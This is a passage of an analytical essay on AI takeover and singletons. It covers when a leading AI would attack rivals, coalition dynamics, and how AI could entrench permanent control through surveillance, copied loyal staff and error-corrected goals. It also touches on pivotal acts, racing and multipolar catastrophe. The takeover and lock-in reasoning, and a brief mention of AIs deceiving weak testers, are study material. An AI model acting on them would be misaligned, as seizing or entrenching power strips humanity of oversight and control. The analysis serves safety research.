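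## Whether the leader would take control, and whether control would last

Someone who gained control of the world's strongest AI systems would still have to decide whether to use them against other countries. The usual example of a leader that held back is the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates this monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The United States did not impose a world order in those four years, but this is evidence of restraint only if it could have imposed one.

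### What the United States could have done

According to Dialogue Review, one option under serious discussion during the American nuclear monopoly was to build up the arsenal, threaten a first strike, and carry it out if the threat failed. President Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, but American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that he did not foresee how angrily Stalin would react. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe anyway.

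*Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes American nuclear power before 1950 as largely a paper tiger. In 1947 only 22 bombers could carry atomic bombs. A war plan from that year called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities and assumed that at least 100 would be available, but the stockpile was barely 50 in June 1948. The planners had to guess the size of the stockpile because the agency that made the bombs kept it secret from them. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions because their aircraft lacked the range to return. Others might never have found their targets, because their maps and photographs were out of date and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

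By 1949 the United States had 170 atomic bombs, more than the 147 that its latest plan required. An official study estimated that the attack would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, though some military advisers thought this figure too low. The Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions in Europe against fewer than 20 Western ones, and an American plan from 1948 began with a retreat to the Rhine. In early 1950, a Pentagon review of the next plan found that the air force could support only a third of the planned flights. The reviewers expected a daylight raid to lose half its bombers and a night raid to lose a third. After three night raids at that rate, (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the bombers would remain.

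So the United States probably lacked a decisive strategic advantage for most of its monopoly. Its record is weak evidence of what a country with such an advantage would do.

Truman's budgets are better evidence of restraint. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion, and he held them to about half of that, partly because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war. A government determined to dominate the world would have spent those years building bombers. The failed proposal for international control also suggests restraint. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, examined the country's position during a move to international control, and where it would stand some years later under a purely national policy. American leaders never made a determined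 effort to turn their lead into a decisive advantage, and by the time the air force was ready for a nuclear war, the Soviet Union had a bomb too.

### Why people hold back, and whether an AI would

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly and gives several reasons why a human organization might not use a decisive advantage. People often care less about further gains once they have enough, so they are unwilling to gamble what they already have. Many follow moral rules that forbid some acts, such as killing millions of civilians, whatever the reward. They may be confused about what they want or unsure what would happen. An organization's members also have to agree and trust one another, which is hard when those who help seize power may be the next to lose it.

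Whether a leader would try to take control depends partly on its attitude to risk. On a scale where ruin is worth 0 and control of the world is worth 100, a comfortable government might value its present position at 90. It would refuse a gamble with equal chances of control and ruin, which is worth 50. An AI that valued resources strictly in proportion to their quantity would accept, as in Yudkowsky's comparison of trading with taking over, because its present position would be worth very little on this scale. A reader in Katja Grace's group similarly suggested that the United States in 1945 would have refused even odds of world domination or destruction, while an AI without aversion to risk or moral rules might have accepted.

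Bostrom thinks all these restraints would affect an AI less. A single system with a definite goal has no factions to reconcile, and it may have no moral rules unless someone gives it some. But its designers might give it strict rules or goals that are easy to satisfy, and being software does not by itself make a system willing to take large risks. If people still direct the AI, their caution and moral limits apply, though the AI may have replaced the subordinates who would have objected.

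*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, agrees that human restraints would bind an AI less, but objects that an AI could find power useful without wanting power over the whole world. An AI with several objectives has to weigh them, and the action that scores best overall may not be the one that leads to control. This argument is convincing if some objectives limit how the AI may act, for example by requiring it to obey the law, but less convincing if they are all things to acquire, because control of the world would help with every one of them.

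The dissertation's practical objections are better. A leader can't disable a rival it doesn't know about. It also has to stay ahead until its takeover is complete, because a rival whose computers it has broken into may find a way to resist before then. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb didn't explode until 1945. A rival can use such a delay to develop a countermeasure, which usually takes less time than developing the means to dominate everyone else.

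### When an attack is worth the risk

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express the decision as a calculation. In the basic version of their Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader always attacks. In the expected-utility version, it attacks only if it expects to do better than by leaving the follower alone. Let p be the leader's estimate of its chance of success, including the chance that the follower never builds a defence. Let S, F and N be the values it places on a successful attack, a failed attack and no attack. It attacks if

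pS + (1 − p)F > N,

which, as long as S is greater than F, is the same as

p > (N − F)/(S − F).

The table uses invented values and a 60% chance of success.

| Case | S | F | N | Expected value of attacking | Chance of success needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 40 | 60 | 76 | 33% | Attack |
| Failure costs more | 100 | −40 | 60 | 44 | 71% | Hold back |
| Peaceful trade is worth more | 100 | 40 | 80 | 76 | 67% | Hold back |

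A failed attack could do the leader more harm if the follower would retaliate, or if other AIs would then refuse to trade with the leader. Peace could also be more valuable if each system produces something the other needs and can't make as efficiently itself.

Neither change helps much against a leader that is almost sure of winning. If its chance of success rises to 92%, it attacks in all three cases. With N at 60, failure would have to be worth less than −400 to deter it, because the chance of failure is only 8%. If success were certain, the value it placed on failure would not matter, and the leader would hold back only if it valued peace at least as much as victory.

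Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to value victory far more than peace, since a surviving rival might obstruct its plans or eventually overtake and attack it. They expect it to value peace only somewhat more than a failed attack. On those assumptions, the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. If a failed attack is no worse than peace, any chance of success makes attacking the better choice.

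The model was meant for a contest between two AIs. The penalty could be much larger for an AI that people could still switch off, or one that attacked a nuclear-armed country. The model also has only one round, so it leaves out timing, which matters too. A leader whose lead is growing can wait until it is more likely to win, while one whose lead is shrinking may have to attack now or not at all.

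The formula also suggests ways to make an attack less attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose giving AIs goals that are bounded, or that put much less weight on the distant future, so that sole control would be only slightly better than sharing power. They also propose limiting what each AI knows about its rivals' capabilities, which would make it less confident of success. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead would also be safer building a defence first, because a rival might destroy it while it was preparing to attack.

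A bargain should in principle leave both sides better off than a damaging conflict. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, following the political scientist James Fearon, think AIs might fail to reach one. Each would know more about its own strength than its rival did and would have a reason to exaggerate it. They would also struggle to trust each other's promises. Suppose the follower hands over a tenth of its computers in return for peace. The leader would then be stronger and could still gain by attacking next year. An agreement would be more stable if the leader gained a great deal from continuing trade, since an attack would end the trade.

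### Coalitions against the leader

Extra rivals make a takeover harder even if they never cooperate. If a leader has a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Millidge argues that the rivals would also join forces. He compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a larger empire has more land, scientists and soldiers with which to grow further. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually keeps pulling away until victory is inevitable. Human opponents see this coming and form alliances against the leader. In Millidge's experience, such games usually settle into two alliances of almost equal strength. He thinks coalitions also became the main obstacle to world domination in history, around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when several European states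 could run large empires but kept one another in check.

Suppose the leading AI has a strength of 40 and its three rivals have strengths of 25, 20 and 15. The leader can defeat any one of them. But if the rivals' strengths add up when they fight together, the leader loses to the two strongest, who have a combined strength of 45, and to all three, who have 60.

The coalition has to act before the leader outgrows it. If the leader's strength doubles every year and its rivals' doubles every two years, the leader becomes stronger than all three together when

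40 × 2ᵗ > 60 × (√2)ᵗ,

where t is in years. This happens after about 14 months. If the doubling times are one month and two months instead, the rivals have only about five weeks to recognize the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Millidge accepts that extremely fast growth would defeat a coalition. If growth slows as AIs get larger, however, the leader's strength levels off, and he thinks a balance between coalitions could then last indefinitely.

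To form an alliance against the leader, the rivals must also know that they are behind. A leader that kept its best systems for internal use might look no stronger than anyone else until it was too late to stop it. Keeping AIs uncertain about one another's capabilities, as proposed, might discourage the leader from attacking, but it would also make it harder for the others to see that they needed an alliance.

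A leader might divide its opponents by offering some of them a share of the gains. Readers in Katja Grace's group debated this using the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. One was struck that a few hundred men had twice conquered empires of millions. Others pointed out that disease had helped the Spanish, and that many local people had joined them because they wrongly believed they would be well placed afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that an AGI could find local allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

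Additional rivals may do less to hold back a leader if they are all similar. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that an attacker has more work to do if its opponents have different vulnerabilities. But if five companies all used the same operating system, a leader that found a serious flaw in it might be able to disable all five at once.

Games probably exaggerate how readily coalitions form. Millidge points out that players can talk to one another instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical states communicated slowly and had other aims. Real states may also hope that another state will stop the leader for them. AIs might communicate more easily than states did, but they would not have to keep fighting. Millidge suggests that they could agree to divide the universe's resources according to how powerful each was. If they also set up a body strong enough to enforce that agreement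 against any of them, that body would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though no AI had defeated the others.

### How AI could make control permanent

A leader that overcame or absorbed every coalition would then have to stay in power. Past regimes have ended because the ruler died without an accepted successor, soldiers or officials deserted, the public rebelled, or a foreign army invaded. A singleton has no foreign rival that could overthrow it, and AI might protect it from the other dangers.

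*What is lock in* cites a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. For example, most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. This claim about feasibility does not imply that anyone will do it.

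An AI ruler would not grow old, and it could continue on another computer if one failed. A human dictator could also have an AI keep enforcing their instructions after they died. Either way, power would not have to pass to a successor with different ideas.

The leader could staff its government with copies of one trusted AI system. Human governments have to recruit new officials every few decades, and people who grew up in different circumstances may reject their predecessors' beliefs. A government of copied AIs could run the same software for as long as it wanted. It would also have no human guards, so a change in public feeling would be much less likely to spread to the security forces.

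Copied staff would make surveillance much cheaper. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 people, as well as informers, and still could not examine everything that people said and wrote. AI systems might analyse every message and recorded conversation, and identify a conspiracy while it had only a few members. Even imperfect surveillance can prevent a rebellion, since most people will not join one if they expect the authorities to catch the first few participants.

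Finally, the ruler's goals could be stored digitally. Paper decays and people misremember, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differ. Suppose each copy of some piece of information has a 1% chance of damage between checks, and the computer keeps whatever most of the copies contain. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

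With five copies, the chance of accidental loss falls to about one in 100,000. More copies can make it as unlikely as anyone wants, provided the failures are independent and someone keeps making the checks.

Later readers may interpret a text differently from its authors even if it is copied perfectly, which is why written constitutions change in practice even when no one amends them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could address this by preserving the minds that interpret its goals as well as the goals themselves. For instance, it could restart an early version of its AI to settle a disputed case.

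Nobody can test claims that control would last for millions of years, and the literature is still small. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* defends the idea more thoroughly, but still only theoretically. *Here Are The Pathways* says researchers have done little empirical work on how an AI-enabled coup might lead to a permanent totalitarian regime.

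### Drift and error

An institution that lasted for millions of years would meet situations its founders had never imagined. If its founding goal was to protect every citizen, and people later learned to copy their minds into computers, it would have to decide whether each copy was a citizen. It could restart the founders' AI to answer, but that AI would know nothing about the intervening centuries, so a newer system would have to explain the situation to it. Whoever wrote that explanation could influence the answer. The institution's policies might therefore drift even if its original goals were perfectly preserved.

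Copies of an AI may also diverge. The dissertation on multi-AI competition assumes that the parts of an AI would never betray the whole, because their interests are identical. This may be true of copies that have just started running. But copies that do different jobs for many years will learn different things unless the institution resets them often, which would also erase much of what they had learned.

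Distance would make control harder to maintain. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun. A copy sent to another star would have to make its own decisions, and the centre would not learn of a rebellion there for years. A singleton could avoid the problem by forbidding interstellar settlement, but Millidge estimates that a power trying to keep competitors from settling distant galaxies might have to enforce the ban for thousands or even millions of years.

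Comparing copies of an AI system reveals accidental damage but not an error in the original, because every copy would contain it. A false belief about physics, or a flaw that appeared only under rare conditions, could affect the entire government at once. Competing states sometimes learn from one another's disasters, and some survive when others collapse. A singleton would have no independent competitor to learn from, though it could maintain several different AI designs to check one another. That would reduce the risk of a shared error but bring back some risk that the AIs would disagree.

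Even a tiny annual risk of collapse adds up over such long periods. If a singleton has a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but almost no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. No human institution provides evidence that a risk this low is possible.

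The calculation changes if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the chance of collapse is 1% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The total risk, however long the singleton lasts, is then less than

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

Such a singleton would have at least a 98% chance of never collapsing from these causes. Its permanence therefore depends less on its initial stability than on whether it can keep finding and removing its weaknesses. Its opponents would have their best chance early, before it had learned from its first mistakes. A singleton that lasted only 1,000 years would still be permanent in practice for the people living under it.

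Some threats might end any singleton, however capable. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate every possible agency, no matter what that agency did. The most likely candidate is the end of the universe, perhaps through heat death, when no usable energy remains and information processing is impossible. Other candidates are the exhaustion of an essential resource and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light and could destroy everything in its path.

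Technically Exists concludes that if an unpreventable threat exists, no singleton could have the power Bostrom's definition requires, to prevent any threat to its own existence. This is correct if the definition is taken literally, but the definition is mainly useful for asking whether any other agency could challenge the singleton. The heat death of the universe would destroy any challenger too, so a singleton could remain supreme for as long as anyone was able to oppose it.

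## Whether one supreme power would be better or worse than many

Permanent control could be disastrous or beneficial, depending on how the singleton uses it. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and gave reasons both for wanting one and for fearing one. Some early AI safety researchers tried to design a good one.

### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom argues that a singleton could avoid problems that independent powers create for one another even when each acts sensibly. In an arms race, two countries may both spend heavily and end up no safer, even without a war. If they do fight, future weapons could cause human extinction. A singleton would have no rival to arm against.

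A singleton could also prevent a wasteful race to settle space. Bostrom drew here on *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who spread from star to star. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches N small ships, which Hanson calls seeds. If one in A seeds survives the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average.

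Hanson showed that N/A, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, must fall to 1 at the leading edge of the expansion. Suppose colonies there wait 100 years and then launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in 500 survives, so that each colony founds two more. Colonies in a less patient group could launch 500 seeds after 60 years and still found one new colony each. That group would gain 40 years per generation, so after 1,000 generations it would be 40,000 years ahead and would reach every new star first. Only colonists who put all their resources into expanding further would remain at the front, and they would have no reason to build anything lasting.

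Bostrom says such a race would burn up the cosmic commons, which is a little stronger than Hanson's result. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, because colonists racing to expand have no use for resources that can't support rapid growth. He also assumed that colonies could not establish property rights, and named coordination among them as a subject for further research. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. A singleton is one way to coordinate, but Hanson's model does not show that it is the only one.

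Colonists with good aims might also win a fair share of the stars by travelling as fast as anyone else and waiting until the race was over to start building good lives. The race would end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe would already carry a huge amount of navigational and engineering data, so an instruction about what to do afterwards would add almost nothing to its weight. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years. The plan works only if the colonists keep their aims throughout and can defend the stars behind the frontier.

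Bostrom worried more generally that competition might not favour anything people value, because natural selection favours whatever reproduces fastest. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he imagined a world of digital minds that can copy themselves, where minds that spend time on friendship, art or play would lose ground to minds that only work. In an extreme version, minds break up into specialized modules that trade with each other, and the world becomes enormously productive although nobody in it is conscious. A singleton could change which minds succeed, for example by taxing those that only multiply.

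Finally, a singleton set up in advance could stop a state, a small group or one person from using a breakthrough to take most of the world's resources. Bostrom admits that whoever took them might also form a singleton, but notes that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. One reason to expect this is that many people would still have enough power to demand a share when it was set up. But the singleton would have to keep its promises after those people had lost the power to enforce them.

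### Nowhere to flee

If a singleton turns bad, the whole civilization turns bad with it, and there are no other states to limit the damage. Bostrom lists several ways other states can limit the harm a bad government does. They may overtake it economically, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their technology, or give its people an example to follow. East Germany faced most of these pressures. Millions of its people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many who stayed could see on West German television how much better their neighbours lived.

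A good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. But those societies would survive only as long as the singleton allowed, so they would protect against its mistakes much better than against malice.

Bostrom also mentions the extra layers of bureaucracy a singleton could add, and the risk of war if one nation tries to impose a singleton on others that can resist. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post arguing that researchers have neglected futures with many powers, objects that an organization with supreme power would attract ruthless people, who would compete for its top positions. The post also argues that such an organization would put less effort into testing its AI systems than a world full of rivals and users would, so an AI could deceive it more easily.

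The same post concedes that a world of many powers has its own dangers, including the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack. These dangers may be the best argument for a singleton. If 100 groups each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a year. A single authority that kept the technology to itself would reduce the risk to 0.1%, if it was no more reckless than each of those groups. States could also agree to restrict dangerous materials, as they do with nuclear fuel, but they would have to keep up with the technology.

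### Designs for a good singleton

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* described a "Sysop" (system operator), a superintelligence that would work in the background of the physical world much as an operating system does in a computer. People could live however they liked, but the Sysop would refuse to carry out an action that harmed someone else without that person's consent. It would have no officials and no policies on most subjects, but it would still be a singleton because nobody could overrule it about what counted as harm.

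Yudkowsky tried to avoid fixing even that much in advance with coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want on fuller reflection. People who knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together" might agree on a Sysop, a set of laws, or an AI that switched itself off. He wanted blocking a change to require less agreement than making one. He also hoped that extrapolating everyone's wishes would remove a motive for fighting over the AI, since no group would gain by being the one to build it.

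Both designs need an AI that understands human values extremely well and acts on them with nobody able to correct it. Yudkowsky later concluded that this was too ambitious for the earliest powerful systems. He proposed using a more limited AI for a "pivotal act", a single action that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. His usual example was an AI that destroyed the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems. He used this to show how much power would be necessary, and said he would not actually recommend it.

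A pivotal act does not have to create a lasting singleton, and its designers would need to specify only one task instead of everything humanity might want. But any project able to carry out his example would have a decisive strategic advantage, at least briefly. Chip factories could also resume production, so the project would have to keep its advantage or persuade governments to enforce the ban.

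Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone attempts it. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them a reason to race, to hide their safety research and to treat it as an enemy. Governments would also have reason to fear it. Critch preferred that many institutions agree on restrictions and enforce them openly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly warns that the mere likelihood of a takeover could lead rival states to attack first. Hanson raised the same concern in 2008 when he wrote about "total tech war".

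Critch's objection is convincing if institutions can act in time. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, and if he is right, a company would not make the world safe just by giving up its plan. But announcing the plan provokes hostility immediately, while the benefit comes only if the company finishes first and its AI works as intended.

### One AI or many?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the survivor is aligned. If a large number of AGIs survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, and these can advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that a world of many AGIs would be safer.

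A lot depends on how many aligned AGIs humanity needs, a number called the critical mass. The table shows the chance of reaching various critical masses if each AGI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Share that must be aligned for humanity to be safe | 1 AGI | 10 AGIs | 100 AGIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| All of them | 10% | One in ten billion | Practically zero |

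Having more AGIs makes the share that is aligned more predictable, but this helps only if 10% is enough. If defence is easy and a few friendly systems can protect everyone, the top row applies. If any one hostile system could release a pathogen that killed everybody, the bottom row applies, and each additional AGI increases the danger.

The calculation also requires the AGIs to fail independently. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on this without arguing for it, and it is doubtful. Developers copy one another's training methods and use much of the same data, so a flaw in one company's approach may appear in everyone's. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all 100 AGIs share the same fate, aligned or not, and a 20% chance that their fates are independent. With the 5% threshold, the chance of safety is then

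0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 98% ≈ 28%.

This is much lower than 98% but still better than the 10% for a single AGI.

The aligned minority would also have to be useful to potential allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and suggest that humans might do the same even if most AGIs were not aligned. The size of the minority matters less than how divided the majority is. If two hostile blocs each have 45% of the power, an aligned minority with the other 10% can decide which of them wins and ask for protection in return, but the blocs can ignore it if they act together. And 10% of the AGIs may have far less than 10% of the power, especially if safety rules have slowed them down.

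Humanity's demands might take few resources to satisfy. An AGI that wants the energy of many stars gives up very little by leaving Earth alone. This is less reassuring early on, when every factory and power station the AGIs could use is still on Earth.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could die as bystanders in wars between AGIs, even if many of those AGIs were aligned. Let u be the chance that a single AGI is aligned, m the chance that a world of many is safe if there is no such war, and d the chance of a war that destroys humanity. The world of many is safer if

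(1 − d)m > u.

With u at 10% and m at 28%, a single AGI is safer only if the chance of a destructive war is above about 64%. If alignment research goes well and each AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned, m rises to about 92%, assuming the same 80% chance of a shared fate. A 3% chance of war is then enough to make the single AGI safer. The argument for many AGIs is therefore much stronger when alignment is likely to fail than when it is likely to succeed.

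A single AGI is mostly a one-time gamble, while a world with many powers may risk war every year. The risk of war adds up over the years unless it keeps falling, and so does a singleton's own risk of collapse.

Competition might also shrink the aligned minority until it was too small to help. Suppose aligned AGIs start with 10% of all resources and grow by 9% a year, because they spend some of their resources on people, while the others grow by 10%. The aligned share falls to about 4% after a century and about 0.1% after five centuries, even if no individual AGI becomes worse. This is Bostrom's point about evolution applied to AI.

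Like the patient colonists, the aligned AGIs could avoid the decline by growing as fast as possible now and helping people later. Future generations could wait for that help, but people alive today need food and land this year. Another remedy would be a tax or rule that all the AGIs had to obey. This would need an enforcer, and one strong enough to control every AGI would be close to a singleton.

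Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion seems right for AI systems that developers don't yet know how to align, if defence is not hopeless. It does not justify a general preference for many powers over one.

So far the comparison has been between worlds that already exist, but getting to either one may be more dangerous than living in it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how nations might respond to superintelligence, gives its author's guesses. If the leading project tries to make one nation dominant, it has a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it tries to keep a balance among nations, the chance is three in four. The author expects it to choose dominance two times out of three, which gives

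2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 5/12,

or a 58% chance of catastrophe overall. The post explains the difference mainly by the route to dominance, where a project would hurry, neglect safety and provoke sabotage.

These are one person's estimates, and the post's categories may not match Bostrom's. One of its "multipolar" futures is an international project in which the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence to serve all of them, which would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The odds are better read as a comparison between taking supreme power and sharing it.

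### National dominance as a policy

Governments have to decide whether to seek decisive power themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, which disagree about whether anyone could control superintelligence and whether it would transform world politics.

- The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to control it, and will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
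- The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and will probably die out or permanently lose its power.
- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without giving one actor control of the world or ending civilization.

The dominance doctrine centers on a singleton ruled by people. The extinction doctrine includes both sudden takeover by one AI and futures in which people gradually hand control to many systems. The replacement doctrine has no singleton, though some of its supporters expect extreme inequality. Many experts hedge between the doctrines, according to Amadori and colleagues, who cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as an example of both dominance and replacement.

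People who accept the dominance doctrine have a reason to race, because if one country is going to dominate, they would rather it was a democracy than a dictatorship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal rather than conquer them. They would give up building superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

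The best argument for racing to develop AGI is that one country's restraint might only let another country develop it first. A bad singleton could be impossible to remove, so it would matter enormously which country was first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions used to argue for racing to build superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care most about survival. They argue that a country would have to get past three dangers to win the race, and that these same assumptions make each danger worse.

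The first danger is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the leader finished its superintelligence project. Rivals might not attack if they didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The leader could try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and staff involved would make that hard. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. Keeping out spies may also provoke an attack, while failing to keep them out would let rivals keep up.

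A project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. An AI able to defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. To provide a decisive advantage, the AI would also have to improve too fast for any rival to catch up, leaving researchers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this failure is. Their argument shows that racers should worry about it more than people who expect slow progress, but someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept the whole argument and still consider the risk small.

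The remaining danger is that the project succeeds and the few people in charge use it against their own country. Whatever gave the United States an advantage over China's army would also give those people an advantage over Congress, the courts and the American army. Those racing want to protect democracy, but a race requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for democratic oversight.

A rational government might still race. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction, so it builds. Someone who cares most about human survival might choose differently. If China's project also had a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would leave only a 0.2 × 10% =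 2% chance of extinction. Building would be safer for humanity only if China's project was more than 50% likely to lose control.

Katzke and Futerman think that the two countries could avoid this choice by holding back together. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a country should hold back if

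10q > 1 + q,

which means that q has to be greater than 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even rather poor inspections could prevent a race.

The threshold is low because a solitary victory is valued at only 2. If victory were worth 9, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, each would race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Believers in the dominance doctrine would assign victory a high value, and believers in the extinction doctrine a low one. Their disagreement about cooperation therefore comes largely from their disagreement about whether the winner could control its AI. Evidence that alignment was easy could make a treaty harder to keep, because it would raise the value of winning.

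Inspections would also have to reveal a secret project without revealing too many other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and to be distinct from ordinary commercial AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power. A commercial company might also build superintelligence in the same data centres that served its customers. Inspectors would then have to find out what the computers were doing, which satellites can't show.

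## AI catastrophe without a singleton

A treaty that kept every country from building its own superintelligence would not remove all the danger from AI. Even if no single agent held supreme power, a terrorist group could release a pathogen that an AI had helped it design, or two nuclear powers could fight a war that AI had made more likely. Both disasters are fairly easy to imagine because people would start them deliberately. It is harder to see how humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI systems if no system ever dominated the rest.

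*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller connected disruptions add up until they cross a critical threshold. Several other writers have described how many AI systems could together cause a catastrophe. Each account drops at least one premise of the early argument for expecting a single dominant system, and must also explain why people couldn't reverse the damage, since no supreme power would be there to stop them.

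### Many services and no central agent

Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology was an early source of the idea of a decisive technological lead, but his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed an alternative to a single superintelligent agent. His slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, argue that AI can automate the tasks that make up research and development. These include the tasks of AI research, so AI helps to improve AI. The result is "comprehensive AI services", a huge collection of systems that do particular jobs, including developing new services.

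In a 2018 talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. The collection of services is general because it can develop any service it lacks. Lee (2021), in the student paper *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, adds that each service has limited resources and time to produce a limited result. For a bridge, for example, one system might propose designs, another might check the loads, and an engineer would choose between the designs. The systems could be far better than any human at structural engineering without having plans of their own.

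Drexler drops the premise that an AI system becomes able to improve itself. In his account, progress still speeds up, but through the work of many systems and the people who direct them. The main danger then comes from how people use AI services. A government could order weapons from the same services that design its bridges, and anyone with access could order an agent with an open-ended goal. Drexler expects agents to exist as one kind of product among others, but a hostile agent would enter a world that already had superhuman services for detecting and resisting it.

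Large language models only partly fit Drexler's account, because one model can do many jobs. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later retrospective, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But developers now sell agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, because customers want them. Drexler describes a way to get superhuman abilities without a supreme agent, but developers may not choose it.

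### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes two catastrophes that might occur if developers fail at intent alignment, which means making AI systems try to do what their operators want.

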